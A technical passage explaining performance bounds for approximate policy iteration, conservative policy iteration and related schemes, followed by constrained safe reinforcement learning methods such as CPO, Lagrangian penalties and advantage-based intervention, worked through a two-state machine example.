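Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, credit this bound to a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $19{,}800\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, and the bound is vacuous if the error anywhere exceeds about 0.005, which is one part in 20,000 of the range of values.

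Policies can also oscillate. Suppose that after the bad update, the agent evaluates the fast-and-push policy exactly and finds that it is worth −7 in A and −10 in B. Repair now beats push, and slow beats fast because a worn machine stays worn under this policy. The next greedy update therefore restores the cautious policy. If the errors of 1.06 return whenever the agent evaluates the cautious policy, training alternates forever between scores of 10 and −7 and never finds the best policy, which is worth 10.53.

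The long-run bound for this cycle is 191, about ten times the largest actual shortfall of 19.5. No smaller constant in the bound would be correct, although Scherrer and Lesner note that many people believe the bound is too pessimistic in general. They describe an example from the 1996 book that reaches it. The states form an endless chain numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1, the agent stays where it is without penalty. In every other state, it can either move down to the next state without penalty or stay and incur one. The penalty is larger further up the chain and approaches $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy always moves down, so it is never penalised. But with errors of size $\varepsilon$ in two states at each update, approximate policy iteration can produce policies that move down everywhere except in one state, where the agent stays and is penalised forever. Each update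 corrects the last mistake and makes a slightly worse one in the state above.

Errors accumulate because the new policy repeats a departure that was judged as if it happened only once. Suppose the current policy is stuck in state 5. Moving from state 6 leads straight into that trap. Staying incurs a penalty but postpones the trap by a step, which makes up for almost all of the penalty. The estimation errors hide the small remaining difference, so staying looks no worse than moving. Staying once would do little harm, but the new policy stays every time. At $\gamma=0.9$, the loss in the bad state is $18\varepsilon$ for the first mistake, $34.2\varepsilon$ for the next and $48.8\varepsilon$ for the one after, and it approaches the bound of $180\varepsilon$ as the mistakes continue. Scherrer and Lesner show that the same chain makes the bound tight for approximate value iteration, which improves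 the value estimates directly without evaluating each policy.

### Looping over recent policies

Since the analysis can't be improved, a better guarantee requires a different algorithm. Scherrer and Lesner keep the last $m$ policies and loop over them, taking the first action from the newest policy, the next from the one before it, and so on. Such a policy is called non-stationary because its choice depends on the time as well as the state. The long-run bound becomes

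$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $19{,}800\varepsilon$ for a single policy, about $2{,}070\varepsilon$ for a loop of 10 policies and $312\varepsilon$ for a loop of 100, and it approaches $198\varepsilon$ as the loop grows. In the chain example, a loop of two policies removes most of the loss. The newest policy stays in the bad state and incurs the penalty once, but the previous policy made its mistake in a different state, so it moves the agent on at the next step.

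With exact values, a non-stationary policy has no advantage because some stationary policy is already optimal. Looping through several policies helps only because it keeps one policy's mistake from repeating at every step. However, even without errors, the version that loops over all earlier policies may not improve at every update, and the version with a fixed-length loop is only sure to improve on a rotated copy of the previous loop. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, extend the approach to a family of algorithms that includes policy and value iteration, and construct a deterministic environment where the loss reaches the new bound.

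### From the largest error to the average error

All of these bounds use the largest error in any state. Kakade and Langford replace it with an average. Let $\mu$ be the real starting distribution, $\nu$ the restart distribution used in training and $\pi$ the policy that their algorithm returns. The stopping rule ensures that no candidate has a large policy advantage over $\pi$ on runs that start from $\nu$. Since the best candidate takes the best action in every state, this means

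$$\sum_s d^{\pi}_{\nu}(s)\,\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a)<\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now an average. Their theorem on the final policy bounds its shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$V^{*}(\mu)-V^{\pi}(\mu)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{*}_{\mu}(s)}{d^{\pi}_{\nu}(s)}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^{*}_{\mu}(s)}{\nu(s)}.$$

The largest ratio is the mismatch coefficient. It measures how badly the training runs under-represent some state that the best policy visits.

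The proof applies the lemma with $\pi$ as the old policy and $\pi^*$ as the new one. The shortfall is then the effective horizon times the average advantage of the best policy's actions, over the states the best policy visits. Replacing each action's advantage with the largest one in its state can only increase the average:

$$V^{*}(\mu)-V^{\pi}(\mu)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \frac{d^{*}_{\mu}(s)}{d^{\pi}_{\nu}(s)}\;d^{\pi}_{\nu}(s)\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

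The largest advantage in a state is never negative, because the policy's own advantages average to zero. We can therefore replace every ratio with the largest one and take it out of the sum. The remaining sum is less than $\varepsilon$, which proves the first inequality. The second follows from $d^{\pi}_{\nu}(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$, since the starting state accounts for a share $1-\gamma$ of discounted time. Kakade and Langford reverse this last inequality in the proof and in the remark after it, but state it correctly earlier in the paper.

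One factor of the effective horizon comes from the lemma. The other arises because the policy may leave a restart state immediately and never return, so it spends only the first step there.

According to Kakade and Langford, the policy chooser only needs to fit the advantages by regression so that the largest error over actions in each state, averaged over states, is below $\varepsilon/2$. But the resulting bound is often vacuous. If values are normalised so that no policy can fall short by more than 1, then with $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a mismatch coefficient of 10 against the restart distribution, the bound is $0.001\times10/0.01^2=100$. Even a perfect restart distribution, with a coefficient of 1, would give 10. To get a bound of 0.1 with a coefficient of 10, $\varepsilon$ would have to be one in a million, and the upper limit on the running time of conservative policy iteration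 would be about $3\times10^{14}$ calls to the policy chooser.

The results are similar for the machine. Suppose the policy is still the cautious one, and half the training runs restart in each state. The best available policy advantage is 0.095, and the two versions of the theorem bound the shortfall at 9 and 10. The true shortfall is 0.53. The reward range alone gives a bound of 10, because the cautious policy is worth 10 and no policy is worth more than 20. If every run restarts in A, the cautious policy never visits B, where the best policy spends 47% of its time. The mismatch coefficient is then infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

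The coefficient also can't be estimated from the data alone, because it depends on which states an optimal policy visits. In practice, estimating it requires knowledge of the problem. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing restart states that an optimal policy probably visits.

### Which policies the data must cover

In 2003 Rémi Munos derived average-error bounds for approximate policy iteration. They require a stronger coverage condition called concentrability. The mismatch coefficient compares the training distribution only with the states the best policy visits, while a concentrability coefficient compares it with the states visited by every policy, including policies that change over time.

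The difference between the two requirements depends on which way round one applies the lemma. Agarwal and colleagues use it in their textbook to analyse fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. It repeatedly fits a function to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by the previous function. Their proof takes the best policy as the old one and the learned policy as the new one, so the states come from the learned policy. Nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will learn, so the data must cover them all. If each regression has a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the data and the concentrability coefficient is $C$, the shortfall is at most

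$$\frac{2\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

plus a term that vanishes as the iterations continue. (The printed lemma lacks the 2, which its own proof requires, and has the two values on the left in the wrong order.) With $C=10$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 63 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is not vacuous, but an error of 0.001 on that scale is already a very demanding assumption.

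Scherrer and Geist (2014), in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration as Boosted Policy Search*, give an example that separates the concentrability coefficient from the mismatch coefficient. From the starting state, the agent can go to any of $N$ states. For each of them, some policy goes there with certainty, so a distribution that covers every policy's next state with coefficient $C$ must give each state a probability of at least $1/C$. These probabilities sum to at most one, so $C$ is at least $N$. With infinitely many states, no training distribution has a finite concentrability coefficient. The best policy's own visitation distribution always has a finite mismatch coefficient, but using it requires knowing, at least roughly, what the best policy does.

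### Four schemes compared

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares approximate and conservative policy iteration with two algorithms that combine features of both. The first is policy search by dynamic programming, which Bagnell and others proposed in 2003 for runs of fixed length. It starts with a policy for the last step, then finds one for the step before, and keeps adding new policies at the front. The second, non-stationary policy iteration, loops over the $m$ most recent policies.

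In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the average amount by which each update falls short of the best one-step choice, $C_*$ is the mismatch coefficient against the restart distribution, and $C_{\text{all}}$ stands for concentrability coefficients, whose form differs between the two rows. The entries omit constant factors.

| Scheme | Bound on the final shortfall | Updates | Policies stored |
|---|---|---|---|
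| Approximate policy iteration | $C_{\text{all}}\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | $C_*\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | one per update |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | $C_*\,\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\varepsilon$ | one per update |
| Non-stationary policy iteration | $C_{\text{all}}\,\varepsilon/\big((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)\big)$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\varepsilon$ | $m$ |

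The guarantee for conservative policy iteration can be arbitrarily better than the one for approximate policy iteration, because $C_*$ can be small when $C_{\text{all}}$ is infinite. But conservative policy iteration takes exponentially more updates. Policy search by dynamic programming has nearly the same guarantee with far fewer updates. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.001 in normalised units, it needs about 760 updates, while the upper limit for conservative policy iteration is 72 million.

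It can take full steps safely because a new policy controls only the first step of the run, while the later steps keep the policies that the algorithm has already chosen and evaluated. The shortfall from the best policy is therefore at most the error at the first step, plus $\gamma$ times the shortfall of the remaining steps from the states that the best action leads to. Unrolling this bound gives a sum of errors along the best policy's path, as in the finite-horizon lemma, so the data need to cover only that path. In approximate policy iteration, a new policy controls every step, and its mistakes can lead to any state.

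The agent has to store all 760 policies, which takes a lot of memory if each one is a large neural network. Non-stationary policy iteration limits the number of stored policies to $m$. Scherrer also proves a bound for this algorithm, with the same main term as the bound for policy search by dynamic programming and a remainder that shrinks as $\gamma^m$.

To test whether these differences matter in practice, Scherrer ran the algorithms on 810 small random environments with 50 to 200 states. The original version of conservative policy iteration was too slow to include, taking several million updates to stop in a trial on a 100-state problem. Scherrer instead used two faster versions, one with a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 and one that searched for a good step size at each update. Approximate policy iteration had the worst average performance and varied the most. The other schemes had similar averages.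 Policy search by dynamic programming varied least, followed closely by a loop of 30 policies. The gaps narrowed in environments where each action could lead to many different states, as expected, since randomness spreads every policy's visits over the state space and keeps the concentrability coefficients small.

The version that searched for its step size usually settled within 10 updates and always within 20. So the original algorithm is slow because its theorem justifies only small steps. Scherrer also warns that the comparison assumes the same $\varepsilon$ for every scheme, although a good update may be harder to find for one scheme than for another.

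### When a local optimum is good enough

Policy-gradient methods search for a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. A local optimum can be far from the best policy, but Scherrer and Geist found that this cannot happen if the class of policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

The argument takes two steps. If we mix a candidate into the current policy, the initial rate of improvement is the effective horizon times the candidate's policy advantage. At a local optimum of a convex class this rate can't be positive for any candidate in the class, so no candidate has a positive policy advantage. That is the same condition as the one under which conservative policy iteration stops, and the theorem on the final policy then applies. If the largest rate of improvement is $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, the result is

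$$V^{*}(\mu)-V^{\pi}(\mu)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{*}_{\mu}(s)}{\nu(s)}\left(\varepsilon+\frac{E}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $E$ measures how far the class can fall short, on average, of the best one-step choice. More training reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $E$.

Convexity is a strong requirement. Many robot policies draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean comes from a neural network, and a mixture of two Gaussians is generally not a Gaussian. Softmax policies, the usual choice for discrete actions, have the same problem. Scherrer and Geist consider finding a useful convex parameterisation an open problem. Conservative policy iteration avoids this problem by storing the mixtures, and Scherrer and Geist show that it is a form of local search over all mixtures of a simpler class.

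Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, explain why a search over a network's parameters can stop at a poor solution where a search over the functions themselves would continue. Suppose a model predicts $\theta^2x$ and the correct output at $x=1$ is 1. At $\theta=0$ the gradient is zero, so training stops, although $\theta=1$ would fit the point perfectly. Their version of conservative policy iteration reuses samples across updates, which reduces the number needed from the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^3$. If every policy in the class covers the states of the best one, the order falls to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the algorithm needs no restart distribution.

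The theorem also holds when the learned policy is compared with any other policy instead of the best one, which is perhaps its most practical form. If engineers have an acceptable controller, they can record the states it visits and use them as the restart distribution. The mismatch coefficient against that controller is then 1, and the bound limits how much worse the learned policy can perform than the controller. The errors are still multiplied by the square of the horizon, so they must be tiny for the bound to be useful.

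### Biased critics

Most current algorithms learn values with a neural network called a critic, whose errors enter the lemma in the same way as the estimation errors above. Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from imagined runs in a learned model of the environment. The model's errors accumulate over a long run. Cutting the run short and using the critic to estimate the rest of the return limits this accumulation but adds the critic's error. If the run stops after one step, the bias in the training target is $\gamma$ times the critic's average error at the next state, apart from any error in the imagined step itself.

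Gupta and Lee's method cuts a run short when a signal computed from the agent's internal representation falls below a threshold. To see whether this could guarantee improvement, they start from the lemma and subtract twice the largest target error from the new policy's average estimated advantage. This subtracted term is multiplied by the effective horizon, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so a largest error of 0.1 cancels a predicted gain of 20. A proof of improvement would need an upper limit on this error. Gupta and Lee say they have none because the signal isn't a calibrated measure of model error and the method may cut a run short exactly where the critic is inaccurate.

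On a simulated running task, the method raised average returns late in training from 653 to 790 with abrupt cut-offs and to 816 with gradual ones, over ten runs each. Part of the gain may come from the method's extra networks, since an agent with those networks but no cut-offs also did better than the standard one.

Convergence can sometimes be proved even when the critic is biased. Liu and colleagues analyse an algorithm that updates its value estimates only once after each policy change, so the estimates generally don't match the current policy. This mismatch breaks the standard analysis, but the general form of the lemma still applies because it allows any function in place of the old policy's value. They prove that, with exact one-step updates in every state, the policy's value converges to the best possible. The bias here has a known source and shrinks during training. When the algorithm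 has to learn from samples, the number needed grows with the seventh power of the effective horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$ that factor is $10^{14}$ for each state and action, before accounting for the required accuracy.

### Errors in rarely visited states

For safety, the mismatch coefficient matters more than the average error. In the earlier case, the only error was to overestimate pushing a worn machine by 2. If one in a thousand training states is B, the average error is only 0.002, counting the largest error over actions in each state. But the resulting fast-and-push policy spends 90% of its discounted time in B, which is 900 times B's share of the data, so the average error on the states it visits is $900\times0.002=1.8$. Multiplying by the effective horizon of 10 gives 18, the whole gap between the predicted gain of 1 and the actual loss of 17.

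More testing on the same kind of data may not reveal the problem. A test set of 1,000 independently drawn states has a 37% chance of containing no worn machine, and a single example would barely change the average.

Training can also make visits to a state rare. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford, the initial policy spends 20% of its time in one of the states. During policy-gradient training, the agent first learns to stay in the other state, and its visits to the first fall to about one step in ten million. Performance then plateaus because the agent visits that state too rarely to estimate a useful gradient.

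The theory's remedy is to restart training runs in the states that matter. If half the machine's training states were B, the average error would be 1 instead of 0.002, and the operator would notice it. But the operator would first have to know that machines wear out, and then provide either worn machines for training or a simulator that models wear correctly.

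## Bounding the change in a safety cost

A worn machine earns less, so an agent that maximises reward has some reason to look after it. Other kinds of harm don't affect the reward, so the designer has to account for them in some other way. One way is to subtract a penalty for each harmful step, but it is hard to know in advance how large it should be. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred massive costs, while a coefficient of 5 kept the cost low but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

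The alternative is to keep the harm in a separate safety cost and limit that.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process adds to the usual model a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and a limit $\ell$. The cost value $V_c^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of costs, and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}(\mu)\le\ell.$$

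There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should adopt cost limits as the standard way to state safety requirements. A limit reflects that a system is often safe enough at some point, after which lowering the cost further is not useful. They also address the objection that someone still has to specify the cost and may get it wrong just as easily as the reward. They reply that people can teach a system costs through the same kinds of feedback they use to teach it rewards. They conjecture that costs will transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

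The performance-difference lemma holds for costs without any change. Its proof only rearranges a discounted sum, and it doesn't matter whether the numbers in the sum are good or bad. With $A_c^{\text{old}}$ for the old policy's cost advantages,

$$V_c^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V_c^{\text{old}}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{new}}_{\mu},\;a\sim\pi^{\text{new}}}\big[A_c^{\text{old}}(s,a)\big].$$

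A positive advantage is now bad news, so the useful bound is the upper one.

Suppose the operator of the two-state machine charges a cost of 1 for each push. The cautious policy never pushes, so its cost value is 0 in both states. Pushing in B has a cost advantage of 1, and every other action has a cost advantage of 0. That includes playing fast in A, because the cautious policy would repair the machine afterwards. The policy that plays fast and push spends 0.9 of its discounted time in B, so the lemma gives a cost of $10\times0.9\times1=9$.

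### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called constrained policy optimization (CPO). It is TRPO with one more condition. Let $G$ be the surrogate gain in reward and $G_c$ the same quantity for the cost. Each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ G(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\text{old}}(\mu)+G_c(\pi)\le\ell,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}}\big[D_{KL}(s)\big]\le\delta.$$

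The cost condition applies to the predicted cost, and the true cost can be higher. By the divergence bound for arbitrary pairs of policies, it exceeds the prediction by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the policies' average total variation distance, where $\varepsilon_c$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The update keeps the predicted cost within $\ell$, and Pinsker's inequality keeps the average distance within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. So

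$$V_c^{\text{new}}(\mu)\le\ell+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The excess doesn't build up from one update to the next, because the bound starts from the limit and not from the old policy's cost. This requires each update to have a solution. If the old policy's cost is far above the limit, there may be no policy in the trust region whose predicted cost is low enough.

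The stricter update includes the penalty for this error in the cost condition. Achiam and colleagues gave up this update because its steps were small. Keeping the old policy satisfies the condition whenever that policy is within the limit.

Even the looser update is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network, so the practical algorithm takes several shortcuts:

- Like TRPO, it solves an approximate version of the problem and then shortens the step until the estimates from the sampled data satisfy the original conditions.
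- If no step in the trust region can meet the cost condition, it ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.
- It builds in a margin by adding to the cost a learned prediction of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. "Soon" meant within 5 or 20 steps in the experiments.

The theorem covers none of these approximations.

The experiments used a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In one task the robot ran in a circle and incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside the safe region, and in the other it collected apples and avoided bombs. The KL limit was 0.01 and the discount factor was 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of 200 steps. The cost limits were 5 or 10 for running in a circle and 0.1 or 0.2 for avoiding bombs. A limit of 10 allows the robot to spend about 5% of its discounted time outside the safe region.

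CPO brought the average cost almost exactly to the limit on the point-mass tasks and approximately to it on the others, while unconstrained TRPO went far over. The added margin helped, but the algorithm nearly met its limits without it. These results are averages over five or ten runs, so half of the runs could have exceeded the limit even where the average met it. On the larger robots, one setting for estimating cost advantages exaggerated how steeply the cost would change, which caused the algorithm to take unsafe steps.

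### Whether the bound rules anything out

Take $\gamma=0.99$, a KL limit of 0.01 and a worst expected cost advantage of $\varepsilon_c=1$. The allowed excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times1}{0.01^2}\approx1{,}400.$$

If a step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$ can't exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous because it allows an excess 14 times that large. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.995, for which the allowed excess is about 5,630 and the largest possible total is 200. Reducing the excess to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, with $\varepsilon_c$ still at 1, would require a KL limit of about five billionths.

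For mixtures, $\varepsilon_c$ shrinks along with the step. The machine's mixed policy, which follows fast-and-push with probability $\alpha$, spends $0.9\alpha$ of its discounted time in B and pushes there with probability $\alpha$, so the true cost is $10\times0.9\alpha\times\alpha=9\alpha^2$. The surrogate predicts no extra cost for any $\alpha$, because the old policy never visits the only state where a push can happen. Both $\varepsilon_c$ and the average distance equal $\alpha$, so the bound is $180\alpha^2$.

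| Weight α | Predicted extra cost | True extra cost | Allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 180 |

The true cost stays within a limit of 0.1 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.105, while the bound certifies only values up to 0.024, so the bound is conservative, but not severely. CPO's cost condition alone would accept every $\alpha$ up to 1, so only the trust region keeps the agent from reaching a cost of 9.

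But the policy need not change by the same amount in every state. CPO limits the average divergence over states the old policy visits, so a change in a state it never visits doesn't affect that average. Suppose the new policy chooses fast in A one time in a hundred and always pushes in B. Its average distance from the cautious policy is only 0.01, but once it has worn the machine out, it never repairs it. It spends 8.3% of its discounted time in B and has a cost of 0.83, more than 900 times the cost of the mixture with the same average distance. The bound allows 1.8, only about twice the actual cost. So we can't assume the bound is equally pessimistic for every policy and divide it by 20.

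### What later tests found

Two years after CPO, Ray and colleagues tested it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The layout changes at the start of every run, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. The researchers compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, which multiply the cost by a penalty coefficient, raising the coefficient during training while the cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. These methods give no guarantee about the policies produced during training.

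The figures below are averages over 18 environments with three random seeds each, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 in every column. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
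| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. CPO earned more reward, but the benchmark ranks any agent that exceeds its cost limit below every agent that stays within it. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on CPO, call the result surprising. At typical settings the theorem allows far larger violations than these, and it doesn't cover the shortcuts used in practice, so the result doesn't contradict it. But the guarantee was a poor guide to which algorithm would stay within its limit.

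Later work supports the same conclusion. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the cost limit to zero for simulated robots that had to reach a goal among hazards. CPO, the Lagrangian method and the other baselines all failed to get their average cost close to zero.

### Correcting a violation

A weakness of Lagrangian methods is that the penalty coefficient lags behind the policy. Achiam and colleagues saw this with their four-legged robot, which stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run at about the 350th update. Its safety cost then jumped before the coefficient could catch up. Starting with a very high coefficient prevented violations on the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce reward.

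Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts at once. Let $g$ be the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If the cost were linear in the parameters, the shortest step back to the limit would have length $g/\|\nabla g\|$. Where the cost is steep, a short step is enough and a longer one would overshoot, and where it is flat the policy has to move further. The algorithm therefore adds to the usual penalty coefficient a term proportional to

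$$\frac{\max(g,0)}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

which disappears as soon as the policy is back within its limit. For this reason the correction doesn't change which policies satisfy the first-order conditions for a solution of the original problem.

In the machine example, the cost is $9\alpha^2$ and the limit is 0.1. If $\alpha$ starts at 0.2, where the cost is 0.36, the first full correction moves it to 0.128, where the cost is 0.147, and the second moves it to 0.107, where the cost is 0.104. The violation shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, because the cost curves upwards and each linear correction falls a little short. The actual algorithm corrects only a fraction of the violation each time because its gradients are noisy.

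In navigation and locomotion tests, Belouadah and colleagues report faster returns to safety than with other Lagrangian and penalty methods, and higher reward among policies that met the limit. Their convergence theorem assumes that some policy meets the limit by some margin, that the reward and cost surrogates are smooth with bounded gradients, and that the penalty coefficient is capped. Under these assumptions, training reaches a point where the gradient and the violation are both below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, in a number of steps that grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of ten multiplies that number by a million. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policies along the way are safe. The method is for recovering from violations, so it presupposes that some violations are tolerable.

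The practical algorithm also departs from the theory in a familiar way. The paper defines the estimated cost with the lemma's exact formula, which averages over the new policy's states. The algorithm instead uses PPO's clipped ratios on the old policy's data, which reintroduces the surrogate's error.

### A threshold on every action

All of these methods predict where the new policy will go and pay for being wrong. There is a way to use the lemma that avoids the prediction. Suppose we have a backup policy that is known to be fairly safe, such as one that brakes. Let $A_c^{b}(s,a)$ be the cost advantage of an action over that backup, and suppose the agent only ever takes actions with $A_c^{b}(s,a)\le\eta$. With the backup in the role of the old policy, the lemma gives

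$$V_c^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V_c^{b}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{new}}_{\mu},\,a\sim\pi^{\text{new}}}\big[A_c^{b}(s,a)\big]\le\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound holds whichever states the new policy visits and however far it is from the backup, because an average can't exceed $\eta$ if none of its terms does. The effective horizon appears to the first power instead of squared, and there is no unknown $\varepsilon_c$. But we need to know the backup's cost advantages in every state the agent visits, and something has to check every action before the agent takes it.

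Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, built a training method on this rule. The learning policy proposes an action, and the backup chooses instead if that action's estimated cost advantage is above $\eta$. The backup's own advantages average to zero, so the combined policy's average advantage is at most $\eta$ in every state, as the proof requires. In their setting, a run incurs a cost of 1 if it enters an unsafe state, which it can never leave. The expected discounted cost is then a probability of failure, weighted towards early failures. At $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the added probability below 1% requires a threshold of 0.0001.

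On the machine, with the cautious policy as backup, any threshold between 0 and 1 blocks push and allows fast. The agent can then switch straight to the best policy, fast and repair, without risking a push. But someone has to know beforehand that push is the action with the safety cost, because the cautious policy's records contain no pushes.

Wagener and colleagues explain that the threshold should apply to the advantage rather than the risk itself, because in some states even the backup will probably fail. A rule that intervened whenever the risk was high would take over permanently in those states without benefit, while the advantage rule intervenes only if the proposed action would increase the risk. The backup therefore has to be safe only from the starting states, not from every state.

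The rule is very sensitive to errors in the estimated costs. If the estimate of the backup's cost is off by at most $e$ in any state and action, the bound on the added cost becomes $(\eta+(1+\gamma)e)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0$, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.99, which is vacuous when the cost is a probability, since a probability can't rise by more than 1. The proof contains a sharper version, which uses the fact that a run can fail only once. For a backup that never fails and a threshold of 0, the sharper bound is 0.67, which is no longer vacuous but is still too large to guarantee much safety.

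During training, the method treats each intervention as the end of the run and adds a penalty of −1. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then learn a policy that avoids interventions, and the designers can remove the check after training. The guarantee for this final policy has an extra term, because its failure probability may rise by as much as its shortfall from the best possible value in the modified environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, values run up to 100, so guaranteeing that the risk rises by less than one percentage point requires a policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best, which nobody can certify for a neural network. While the check is in place during training, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the policy has learned.

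The check can also reduce reward if good policies would trigger it. The final policy may fall short of any comparison policy by up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the comparison policy triggers an intervention, in addition to its own shortfall. If that probability is 10% and returns are on a scale of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, the loss from interventions could be as much as 20.

In the experiments, a point robot had to follow a circle within a safe region, and a simulated two-legged runner had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. On the runner, the method caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and the other baselines, and its final policies performed about as well as CPO's. One version used a simple check based on the predicted height after the next action. It had no violations in training, but its policies were consistently unsafe once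 the check was removed. Wagener and colleagues think that this check sometimes rejected every available action, leaving the agent nothing safe to learn. Versions that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without the check.

### Rare disasters

All these methods still limit only an expected cost. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that such a limit treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose instead to measure safety during training by the expected maximum number of consecutive steps with a cost.

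Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed a small test in which the option with the lower average cost has a higher risk of a very large cost. An agent crosses a grid of snow and ice. Each snow tile costs 2. Each ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which happens one time in ten. An ice tile therefore costs 1.5 on average, so an agent that minimizes only expected cost prefers ice. On a path of six tiles, without discounting, ice costs 9 on average and snow always costs 12. But on 11% of runs over ice, the agent slips at least twice and the cost is 23 or more. CPO and unconstrained PPO both learned to take the ice.

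Choosing a better cost is part of the answer. If the cost is 1 for the first entry into an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, as in Wagener and colleagues' setting, then the expected cost is itself a probability of disaster, and the objection mostly no longer applies. Tangri and Calliess point out that such a signal is hard to learn from because it is nearly always zero, and that the agent has to enter an unsafe state before it receives a nonzero cost.

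Zhao and colleagues limit the largest single-step cost in a run instead of the total cost. They add the largest cost so far to the state and count only the amount by which each new step exceeds it. These excesses add up to the largest cost in the run, so the expected maximum is an expected sum and the finite-horizon version of the lemma applies. If costs are 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability that a run has any unsafe step.

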